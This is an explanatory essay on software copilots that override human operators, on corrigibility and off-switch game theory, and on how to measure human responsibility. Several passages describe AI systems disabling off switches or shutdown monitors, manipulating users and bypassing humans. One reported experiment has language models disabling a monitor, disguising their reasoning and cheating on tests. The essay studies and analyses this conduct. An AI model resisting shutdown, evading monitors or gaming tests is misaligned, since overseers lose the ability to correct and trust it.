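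Pilots may not choose well if they set the software's share of control themselves. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes a study in which 24 people used a robot arm that blended their joystick commands with the software's. When the researchers varied the robot's share without disclosing it, most people judged two settings to be equal if they differed by 0.1. More people were right than wrong only when the difference was at least 0.2. In a separate task, participants could set the share themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. The average setting stayed at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, and in two-thirds of trials participants did not touch the dial while the arm was moving. Collier and colleagues suspect that the starting value influenced people and that using the dial took too much attention.

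This makes it hard to treat a setting as the operator's choice just because the operator could have changed it. Whoever picks the default has often picked the setting in use. That person decides how bad a command must be before the software overrides it, and so chooses between accidents where a poor command gets through and accidents where the software replaces a good one. An operator who does not know the tolerance cannot plan around it or tell which movements were their own, and so lacks some of the knowledge that moral responsibility normally requires.

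### Tests in a game and on a drone

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots. One, the "laggy" pilot, played almost optimally except that at each step it had an 85% chance of repeating its previous action, much like a person with slow reactions. With the copilot's help, its success rate rose from 0.150 to 0.287 and its crash rate fell from 0.750 to 0.186. About 53% of assisted flights ended in neither a successful landing nor a crash, compared with 10% of unassisted ones, so the copilot mostly turned crashes into milder failures.

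The match between copilot and pilot also mattered. The pilot that only steered had a success rate of 0.46 with a copilot trained alongside it, but 0 with a copilot trained alongside the laggy pilot. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) still describes the choice of pilot model as a central design challenge. For a deployer, this means a copilot that works well for one operator may fail the next.

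Twelve people then played the game, 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot. The researchers had made the game easier by strengthening the craft's legs, because the standard version was too hard for human players. With the copilot, every participant succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Players found it helpful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft, which slowed the descent.

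The human-copilot team succeeded more often than the copilot flying alone, but it also crashed more often. The higher crash rate does not show that the people made the system less safe in any useful sense, because a copilot with no information about the flags can avoid crashing by staying in the air. In the simulations, that copilot landed successfully only 2.6% of the time. The craft cannot succeed unless someone commits it to a landing, which also risks a crash. The same comparison could mislead an accident inquiry, since the software crashing less when it flies alone does not show that the operator flew badly.

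Reddy and colleagues also tried the method on a real quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. Four people had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object, such as a red chair. They could see only through the drone's camera, which made the pad hard to find. The copilot received the pad's position but not the choice of object. People succeeded far more often with the copilot. Again, the team did better than the copilot alone but also crashed more, counting any landing outside the pad as a crash.

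The drone experiment had four participants, and the researchers call its evidence mainly anecdotal. A more important limit for the question of override is that the copilot never replaced an active command, because the tolerance was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise. The experiment therefore tested a fast form of traded control. The evidence that people do better when software overrules them came from the game.

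Newer policies can still work well when an active human overrides them. In *SAPS*, the "takeover" rule, which worked like the drone's copilot, had the highest success rate of the three rules on the real arm. But in simulation, the rule that adjusted the robot's share of control according to its agreement with the human succeeded more often (75.0% against 65.5%).

### Overriding only when every goal favours it

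A copilot that is always active may interfere when the pilot needs no help. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to make the copilot intervene only when the pilot makes a clear mistake. Their copilot is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into examples like those in its training data. It adds some noise to the pilot's command, then removes it so that the command moves closer to what an expert would do. In earlier diffusion copilots, the amount of noise worked much like a tolerance setting. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025), a system for handing over control of a car, also uses the amount of noise this way, and a ratio of 1 gives the copilot full control.

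IDA, short for interventional diffusion assistance, adds a test before the copilot may act. The software compares the pilot's action with the copilot's for each goal the pilot might have. It scores +1 if the copilot's action has the higher value for that goal and −1 if the pilot's does, and then takes the average:

A = (1/G) × [sum over goals g of sign(Q(copilot's action | g) − Q(pilot's action | g))]

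G is the number of goals, and the copilot intervenes only if A = 1. Their version of Lunar Lander had nine possible landing sites. If the copilot's action is better for all nine, A is 1 and the copilot takes over. If it is better for eight and worse for one, A is 7/9, or about 0.78, and the pilot's command is carried out. A pilot heading for an unlikely site therefore keeps control as long as the command makes sense for that site.

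This removes α, but a designer still has to decide which goals count as possible. The test also ignores the size of the improvement, so the copilot overrides the pilot even when its action is only very slightly better for all nine sites. McMahan and colleagues proved that IDA does no worse than the pilot when the pilot is nearly optimal, and no worse than the copilot when the pilot is very poor. For pilots in between, who presumably include most people, they proved a weaker bound that allows some loss of performance.

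Eight people with no experience of the game each played it 270 times, divided equally between flying alone, flying with an always-active copilot and flying with IDA. The average results were:

| | Landed at the site | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

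The always-active copilot had the fewest crashes, but it often prevented the craft from landing or landed it in the wrong place. Anyone choosing between the two must decide how many missed landings are as bad as one crash, and the answer would differ between a game and an aircraft.

The players did not know which version they were using, and they rated their influence on the craft's path about the same with IDA as when flying alone. Yet IDA intervened most often at the start of a flight and near touchdown, when the craft is most sensitive to errors. A player's account of a crash could therefore be unreliable, as with the robot arm. By contrast, users of *Assistron* (2026), which combines a joystick with a pretrained robot model, trusted it less than a joystick alone, even though they found it easier to use.

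### A language model that chooses between plans

In *SAFe-Copilot*, the arbitration rule is a large pretrained model. Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues (2025), at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, designed the system for cars that normally drive themselves. It has two modes. In the first, the driver steers or brakes, and a vision-language model, OpenAI's o3, infers why from camera images and a written description of the car's state, the driver's actions and the software's plan. It then selects the driver's plan, the software's plan or a combination. In the second mode, the car requests human input when its planned paths differ too much from each other or change too much from one moment to the next.

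The researchers tested the first mode in 40 simulated scenarios, such as a car door opening into the lane. A "mock human" proposed a correct plan in 75%, 50% or 25% of cases. The system accepted every correct human plan at all three levels. But when the mock human was right only 25% of the time, 20% of the human plans the system accepted were wrong. In a survey on the same scenarios, 38 people agreed with the system's choices in 92% of cases.

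Nguyen and colleagues tested the second mode on 180 simulated driving scenarios. The collision rate was 46.1% when the software drove alone and 38.9% when it could ask for help. This shows a benefit from adding human input, but not from overruling a driver. The survey respondents also judged still images, with time to think and without having control taken from them. The researchers leave more extensive testing with live drivers to future work.

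Responsibility is harder to trace in this design than with the tolerance rule, where an engineer can point to a number and explain what it does. In *SAFe-Copilot*, the designers chose a model and wrote its instructions, but a different company trained it, and nobody specified how it should weigh a driver's plan against the software's in a given scene. The model writes an explanation of its choice, which could help an investigator but may not match how the choice was made.

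### What a log must contain

After an accident, an investigator would want to know whether the software overrode the operator and why. The training memory used by Reddy and colleagues answers only part of this. It stores the state together with the pilot's command, the executed action, the reward and the next state. Comparing the two commands reveals an override, but the memory holds neither the values nor the tolerance that produced it. A sufficient log for each moment would contain:

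- the pilot's command, with a deliberate "do nothing" kept separate from an untouched control;
- the command that the machine executed;
- the estimated value of every available action, because the threshold depends on the best and the worst;
- the tolerance at that moment, which gives the threshold.

It should also identify the version of the network. Reddy and colleagues' copilot kept learning between games, so an investigator who recalculated the values later might get different numbers.

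In the six-action example, such a log would contain a command worth 3, a threshold of 4 and a replacement worth 5, which would show that the software followed its rule. The investigator could also work out that at α = 0.75 the threshold would have been 2.5 and the pilot's command would have gone through, so the choice of 0.6 was one of the causes of the override. If the copilot had instead replaced a command worth 5, the software would have broken its rule, and the investigator would look at whoever wrote or maintained it.

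Other designs need different records. For IDA, the log must include the list of goals and the values of both actions for each goal. For *SAFe-Copilot*, it must include the images, the instructions, the model version and the full answer, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In the brain-computer interface described in UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), software helps infer what the user wants from brain signals. The "pilot's command" is therefore already an estimate, and the log should keep the signals behind it.

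All of this is within current practice. Collier and colleagues recorded the assistance level, joystick input, arm movements and video for each trial, and proposed measuring the angle between the user's command and the executed one. A large angle shows that the software changed the command, but not why.

### Why estimated values are weak evidence

The logged values explain why the software acted, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if it had not. For example, values of 3 for the pilot's command and 5 for the copilot's would explain the override without establishing that it improved the odds of avoiding the accident.

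The pilot's command never took effect, so nobody can check its predicted value against the outcome. In Q-learning, that value also assumes that every later action is the one the network rates best, while IDA's values assume that an expert takes over. But an investigator needs to know what would have happened with this pilot still at the controls, and a beginner might have wasted a good position or recovered clumsily from a bad one.

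The estimates may also be wrong. Q-learning picks the highest of several uncertain values, which favours those that are too high by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a corrected method, double Q-learning, reduced this overestimation by a factor of three to five on a set of Atari games. Reddy and colleagues used that method, but it does not remove the error entirely. The survey adds that a network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still give badly wrong values elsewhere. McMahan and colleagues found that their value estimates were similarly poor in unfamiliar states until they trained from randomly chosen starting positions.

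The software is especially likely to misjudge actions it has rarely seen anyone take. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when a system learns from fixed records, it has too little data on such actions to correct a mistaken value. An overriding copilot can create the same gap in its own data. If it wrongly gives a command a low value, it blocks the command and so collects no evidence that the command would have worked.

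Even perfectly accurate values would not be enough to determine whether another command would have prevented a particular failure, because they are averages. Two commands might each succeed in half of all landings. Both might succeed in calm air and fail in wind, or one might succeed exactly when the other fails. Records of past landings, with one command tried each time, could look identical in both situations. But after a failed landing, the other command would also have failed in the first situation, while it would have saved the craft in the second.

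In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) note that identifying what would have happened requires assumptions beyond the observed data. They make those assumptions explicit for a simulated sepsis patient treated jointly by a clinician and an AI system. After one failed treatment, they estimate an 82% chance that the patient would have recovered if the clinician had overridden the AI at a particular step. They attribute about 46% of the override's effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to its direct effect on the patient's condition. An estimate based only on the overridden action would omit the effect of those later actions.

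An investigator could similarly replay a copilot accident many times in a simulator, with the pilot's command in place of the copilot's override. A model would simulate how that pilot would have behaved afterwards. The answer would depend on how realistic the simulator was. The one used to train the drone's copilot treated the drone as a single point with no outside forces acting on it, so a replay there could not show the effect of a gust of wind.

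## An off switch in the hands of a fallible human

A copilot that can replace a pilot's commands may or may not let the pilot turn it off. AI safety researchers study that second matter under the name of corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the definition from which much later work starts. On their account, a corrigible system:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
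- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

They had programmers in mind, but in shared control the person at the switch is usually an operator, who may know much less about the software.

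A simple machine stops when someone presses the off switch, but a system capable enough to plan around the switch has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Whatever its goal, it will almost always achieve more of it by continuing to run.

One remedy is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses the button, but a reward that is too small or too large creates a bad incentive. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 points. If shutting down on request is worth 3, the system gains by disabling the button, if that is easy to do. If shutting down is worth 20, the system gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems occur, and showed that making the two outcomes equally valuable removes both incentives, leaving the system indifferent to the button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point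 out that an indifferent system still has no reason to keep the button working, or to avoid building subsystems that ignore it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure what the human values. When considering an action, the robot can take it at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or press the off switch. The human knows what the action is worth but cannot write that knowledge down for the robot.

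Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The expected values are:

act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch off: 0

wait for a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the human stops the bad actions and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other two options, however confident the robot is. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

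Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad:

wait: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Waiting beats acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot instead puts the probability of a good action at 0.95, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the limit falls to 0.05. In both cases the limit equals the robot's own estimate of the chance that the action is bad, so the robot defers only to a human who errs less often than it expects to err itself. An overconfident robot can therefore fail to defer when it should. If the true probability of a good action is 0.6 but the robot puts it at 0.95, it will bypass a human who errs 10% of the time and get an expected value of 2, when waiting would have given it 5.

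The robot has more reason to defer when a bad action would do more damage. If a bad action does 100 units of damage instead of 10, a robot that is 95% confident should defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. This protection works only if the robot's estimate of the damage is roughly right.

The kind of error matters too. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's best choice when the human's error rate differs between good and bad actions. Let f be the share of good actions that the human wrongly stops and m the share of bad actions that the human wrongly allows. With the original stakes and a confidence of 0.95, waiting is worth:

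9.5 − 9.5f − 0.5m

A human who approves everything has f = 0 and m = 1, so waiting is worth 9, the same as acting. But a human who catches every bad action and wrongly stops just 6% of the good ones gives this robot a reason to bypass the switch. A robot's willingness to wait is therefore poor evidence that the human is an effective check on it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error differently, on the assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

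P(human allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

U is the action's value and β measures how error-prone the human is. With β = 5, the human allows an action worth −1 about 45% of the time but one worth −10 only 12% of the time. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is:

Δ = σ² × R − |μ| × P(correction)

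R is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's button presses are not random, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were.

Sometimes the calculation rightly favours ignoring the human. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because a toddler's reasoning is limited. According to the paper, this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. The distinction matters for assistive robot arms, whose users may have sound judgement but move their hands slowly.

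A robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them, so designers cannot simply make it as unsure as possible to secure its deference. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking and that the human's choice is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

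### Whether robots should obey

*The Off-Switch Game* concerns a single decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a long series of orders and decides whether to follow each one. The robot estimates the human's preferences from past orders, assuming that people give better orders more often than worse ones. An assistive arm infers a user's goal from a joystick in a similar way, and the paper discusses such arms as a related case.

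A robot that always obeys can do no better than the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues proved that if the human sometimes errs, an ideal robot that infers the human's preferences does at least as well as an obedient one at every step, and better overall. As its estimate of those preferences improves, it comes to follow only the orders that serve them best. Its advantage over the obedient robot is eventually largest with the most error-prone people, although it also takes longest to learn from their orders. In the paper's examples, a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

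But the robot's model of the human may be wrong, and the paper's simulations show how much this matters. The simulated human cared about ten features of each action. When the robot's model left some of them out, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Javdani and colleagues' feeding arm, which kept undoing its users' corrections, also had a model that left something out, in this case camera errors.

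As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey every order during a trial period, ten orders long in their simulation, while checking how often its model would have led it to follow a person's first order. With the estimation method they recommend, an adequate model should nearly always lead the robot to follow that order. If the robot would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually choose which orders to follow but should err on the side of obedience for now.

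The rule by which the robot learns what people want may also be wrong, and then more learning does not help. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who instruct a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by voicing their dissatisfaction. The system would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

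Milli and colleagues' theorem shows what is lost by obeying when the model is right, but an operator usually cannot check whether it is. This supports treating the order to stop as a special case, because people need it to repair a faulty model.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt worked out what must be true for an off switch to protect the person holding it. They set three conditions:

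- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given the information they have, letting the system continue has a lower expected value than stopping it.
- **Caution:** the expected value of shutting down is at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the system's expected value to the human is not negative. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for a stop and an obedient system complies. Caution ensures that stopping does no harm on average. Without caution, a system could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable, because even a vigilant human would not switch it off if doing so would cause a disaster.

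Vigilance is a demand on the human, whereas obedience is a demand on the machine. The machine can undermine vigilance by deceiving people or withholding information, and Carey and Everitt require it to do neither. But a tired or badly trained operator can fail to be vigilant even when the machine has done nothing wrong. Carey and Everitt therefore describe the combined property as a joint one, which a system has only in relation to a particular human and interaction, so the same robot could meet all three conditions with one operator but not with another.

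Vigilance also requires constant supervision, which Carey and Everitt accept may be impractical. Because the condition depends on what the human knows, a person who knows nothing can satisfy it by always requesting shutdown, which makes the system useless. Better information about what the system will do lets the same person stop it less often.

The alternative is a system that works out for itself when it ought to stop. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and disobeys the user's request, yet benefits the user because it correctly infers what they value and shuts down whenever it should. But if the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot would harm them and they could not stop it. Milli and colleagues' measure, the reward the robot earns, does not count this drawback of selective obedience separately.

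### Two results from 2025

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) used two small examples to prove that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. In the first, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The human ends up with −2 even though the robot waits for permission, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone. An attentive overseer could have reduced the loss to 1 but not avoided it. In the second example, an action has a small positive value, and the robot disables its off switch and carries the action out, so the human benefits but has no control over the robot.

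Nayebi also proposed a design that secures corrigibility by giving the robot five objectives in strict order of weight: wait for the human, keep the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last, do the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify bypassing the human. In a single round, such a robot always waits, however sure it is and however often the human errs. This removes the erosion seen in the off-switch game, but the robot waits even when acting would be worth more. In the example with a confidence of 0.95, acting is worth 9, while deferring to someone who errs half the time is worth 4.5.

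The design's guarantee that the human benefits depends on vigilance and caution, which Nayebi assumes rather than derives. The proofs also assume that the task's value has a known upper limit. When the robot has to learn its objectives, the bound on the chance of failure depends on how accurately it learns them. Much of the difficulty then lies in reliably measuring things such as truthfulness and irreversible effects.

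Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from an existing goal and alters it so that the system accepts correction. The method first gives the system a way to refuse a shutdown request at no cost, which removes any reason to take costlier steps such as disabling the button. It then rewards each action as though the system were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

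new reward = (predicted value of the action if the system refuses correction) + (δ if it accepts)

In one of Hudson's examples, a robot has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can make a detour to disable the request first. With invented values and δ = 0.1, the rewards might be:

| Plan | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
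| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the request first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the request first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses to shut down. If its designers only forbid refusal, it makes the detour, because 9 is more than 5. Under the new reward, the best plan is to go straight and accept shutdown. The system collects its reward for each choice immediately and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. Hudson proved that the transformed goal also gives the system a reason to accept an interruption partway through an action, which an operator would need if a robot arm were already moving towards someone's face.

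The result assumes that corrections arrive through channels the designers have designated, and that interfering with those channels carries at least some penalty for the system. It also assumes that the original goal is "basic", meaning that it assigns no intrinsic value to which goal the system has. The claim that corrigibility does not reduce performance also requires that the same action lead to the same results whatever goal lies behind it.

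Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code that could pass its tests only by cheating, and Hudson warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor and had only the goal of passing the tests, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated in 92.2% of cases. As in Nayebi's first example, the models left people free to correct them but went on doing the wrong thing until someone did. Hudson adds that a corrigible system also accepts changes for the worse, so it matters who has access to the channel.

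### Replacing a command and refusing to stop

The definition of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues covers attempts to alter a system or turn it off, but not steering commands. A copilot can therefore replace a command that its tolerance rule rates as too poor and still be corrigible, as long as it stops intervening when the pilot tells it to. The same would be true of a car that blocked full throttle on a residential street, if the driver could turn that feature off.

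A copilot that overrides a command should be treated differently from one that refuses to turn off. A pilot whose command is wrongly overridden can usually issue another or turn the copilot off, but has no remedy left if the copilot refuses to turn off. Milli and colleagues' case for selective obedience is therefore much stronger for single commands than for stop orders. Even for single commands, the case is weaker close to the ground, where the pilot may not have time to issue a second one.

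A copilot that replaces commands must meet further conditions to be corrigible in practice. The first is a stop control that the arbitration rule never evaluates. The Lunar Lander copilot had none, since it rated "engine off" like any other action. A car's brake pedal poses a similar problem, because pressing it can be ordinary driving or an order to stop. Hudson's designated channels solve this problem in theory, but a designer still has to decide which physical controls count as such channels.

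The pilot's settings need the same protection. A pilot who raises the tolerance to 1, so that the copilot carries out every command, is trying to alter the system. A copilot that kept replacing commands after that would be incorrigible even if its off switch worked.

The pilot also has to be able to notice the overrides, and players assisted by the IDA copilot may not have noticed them. Someone who does not know that the software is changing their commands has little reason to turn it off. A silent copilot may not break the rule against deception, because that rule concerns what a system tries to do, but it makes vigilance much harder.

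Finally, stopping has to be safe. If a drone's copilot switches off in mid-air, a beginner may suddenly have to control an unstable craft. Carey and Everitt suggest that shutdown should ideally mean that a system stops influencing the world and responsibly returns control to the user. A copilot could reasonably level the drone before handing over control, but the designer has to set a time limit on that manoeuvre, because without one the copilot could delay a stop order indefinitely.

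### What the holder of the stop button can answer for

An operator's responsibility for a machine they can stop depends on their information, time and skill. An operator who watches a drone drift towards a crowd for ten seconds, knows which button stops it and does not press it has little excuse, but an operator can also have the button without the information, time or skill to use it well.

A human with an off switch may lack the information to use it well. Suppose the human in the first off-switch example cannot tell good actions from bad ones. Always pressing the button yields 0 and never pressing it yields 2, so it is better never to press it. Four in ten actions will then do harm, even though the human could have stopped each one and chose as well as anyone could have.

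Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which each side knows something the other does not. A user wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI assistant knows only whether the code for the job suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

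| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without revealing which code it has, a rational user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running the old code without asking and asking only about the new code. So even a perfectly rational user may lose the chance to decide because they know too little. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would rise to 2.

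When the assistant always asks, half of the jobs approved by the version 2.0 user fail. It would be a mistake to blame the user for those failures, since approval was the right choice given what they knew. It is more useful to ask why nobody showed them the type of code. However, Garber and colleagues also proved that giving the human more, but still incomplete, information can make the best-performing assistant defer less often.

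The person holding the off switch may also have too little time to use it well. Wängberg and colleagues mention share trading in milliseconds, where people cannot process the data fast enough to decide well. A person also could not approve each movement of an assistive arm that responds many times a second. They could only watch the general course of events and press the button once something looks wrong. If a drone needs a second to stop and the danger becomes visible half a second before impact, pressing the button would not prevent the collision, so on Porter and colleagues' test, failing to press it is not a cause of the collision.

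Skill includes recognising that a machine is misbehaving and knowing what to do after it stops. The toddler in the self-driving car can do neither. An experienced user of an assistive arm may be able to do both and still be unable to reach a small button quickly. That user needs a switch that is easier to use, and weak hands do not justify giving the software more authority.

These limits affect the four senses of responsibility differently. A deployer can assign the duty of watching a machine to someone who lacks the power to carry it out. Moral responsibility shrinks when the person holding the switch lacked the knowledge or ability to act differently, but the law may still hold that person liable. For the same reasons, advocates of meaningful human control (discussed in a later section) ask for more than a working switch.

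If the person holding the off switch could not have used it well, the inquiry should turn to the people who decided what that person would see, how quickly the machine would stop and who would watch it. Carey and Everitt expect more controllable AI to make it easier to hold designers, as well as users, accountable. The same reasoning applies to deployers. Suppose a hospital gives one technician the stop buttons for twelve robots in different rooms, and one robot injures a patient while the technician is watching another. The technician could have stopped that robot, but the hospital had arranged for most of the robots to run unwatched.

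## Measuring each party's share when an operator acts on an automated alert

The technician with twelve stop buttons had the authority to act but little chance of affecting the outcome. Douer and Meyer built their ResQu model to measure that gap. In the model, a person receives an automated classification, such as "target" or "defective part", and always makes the final decision on whether to act. The model uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to estimate how much of the result is the person's own contribution.

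### Uncertainty as a yardstick

Entropy measures how hard something is to predict, in units called bits:

H(X) = −[sum over outcomes x of p(x) × log₂ p(x)]

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits, because "heads" is nearly always the right guess. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0.

Conditional entropy, written H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information, H(X) − H(X | Y), measures how much knowing Y helps to predict X.

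Douer and Meyer define the human's share of causal responsibility as the fraction of the uncertainty in the outcome that remains once the automation's part is known:

share = H(Z | all that the automation measured, concluded and selected) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the whole system carries out. In the case of an alert, the operator's decision settles the action, so the formula becomes:

share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

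X is the operator's decision and Y is the alert. The operator's share is 0 if the alert completely determines the decision and 1 if the alert doesn't help predict it.

Suppose the alert is on half the time, and the operator does what it indicates 95% of the time, whether it is on or off. The operator then acts half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. Knowing the alert's state still leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the action, because the operator departs from the alert 5% of the time. The operator's share is therefore 0.29. If the operator follows the alert 99% of the time, the share falls to 0.08.

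### Good judgement and random error score the same

The formula doesn't measure how good the operator's decisions are. Suppose the alert is wrong 5% of the time. A skilled operator overrides it in exactly those cases and is always right. A careless operator also overrides it 5% of the time, but at random, and is wrong in 9.5% of cases. Both have a share of 0.29, while an operator who ignores the alert and tosses a coin has a share of 1.

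The formula gives odd results in two other cases. An operator who always does the opposite of what the alert indicates has a share of 0, because anyone who knows the alert can predict the decision. For an operator who approves everything, H(X) is 0, so the share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

The share also doesn't depend on the stakes. An operator who overrides the alert 1% of the time would have a share of 0.08 even if each override prevented a disaster. The share therefore measures how far the operator's decisions vary independently of the automation. Determining whether that independence helps also requires comparing the results with and without the operator.

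### When a human in the loop contributes little

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or not, while an operator decides whether to engage. They assumed that 20% of the objects were real targets. They described each party's ability by its detection sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average reading for targets and the average for other objects. A party with a sensitivity of 0 cannot tell targets from other objects.

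The operator's share of responsibility depended mainly on how the operator's sensitivity compared with the automation's. When the automation was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share was below 20%, and when it was more than three times as sensitive, the share was close to 0. When the two were equally sensitive, the share was 40% to 60% if both were good and 60% to 80% if both were poor, since the operator has little reason to defer to a poor alert.

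The operator's share also depended on their priorities. When the automation was three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share was under 10% if the system was tuned to weigh the possible errors as the operator did. It rose to between 40% and 50% when their thresholds for calling something a target differed by a factor of more than ten. An operator who cares much more than the designers about not hitting a civilian has good reason to distrust even an accurate system, because it was tuned to different priorities.

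Many governments promise to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that the weapon fires only if the operator authorises it. A weaker arrangement, "on the loop", lets it fire unless the operator aborts. In the model, the operator has the same share of responsibility under both arrangements, because the same information leads to the same decision. However, the model does not include the time the operator has to react. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands for a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile", and warn that organisations may include people merely to satisfy a rule.

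These results describe an ideal operator, who is rational, knows how good the automation is and has independent information about each object. The calculation also assumes that the statistics of the whole system stay constant, so it does not cover an operator who is still learning or getting tired.

### What people did in the laboratory

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares the model with the real behaviour of 60 students who played a factory inspector. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items made up 40% of the total and tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

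Half the students saw rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and half saw rectangles that overlapped heavily. Every student worked with both a weak system (69% of items classified correctly) and a strong one (87%). Afterwards they rated how much they had relied on the system, and Douer and Meyer converted the answers into a 1-to-7 score for felt responsibility.

| Student's ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
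|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The measured shares rose and fell as the model predicted, with one large exception. Students with low ability should have left almost everything to the strong system, but they overestimated their own skill, and their share was 46%. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, while the system's own was 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the light. Here a larger human share led to worse decisions, as in the example of the careless operator.

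Felt responsibility followed the same pattern as the measured shares, but it was measured with questions about reliance on the light, not about who should answer for a mistake. Students were asked separately whether a person aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Low-ability students' answers averaged 4.3 out of 7 for the strong system, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. People may therefore think that a person remains responsible for a task even when that person contributes little to it.

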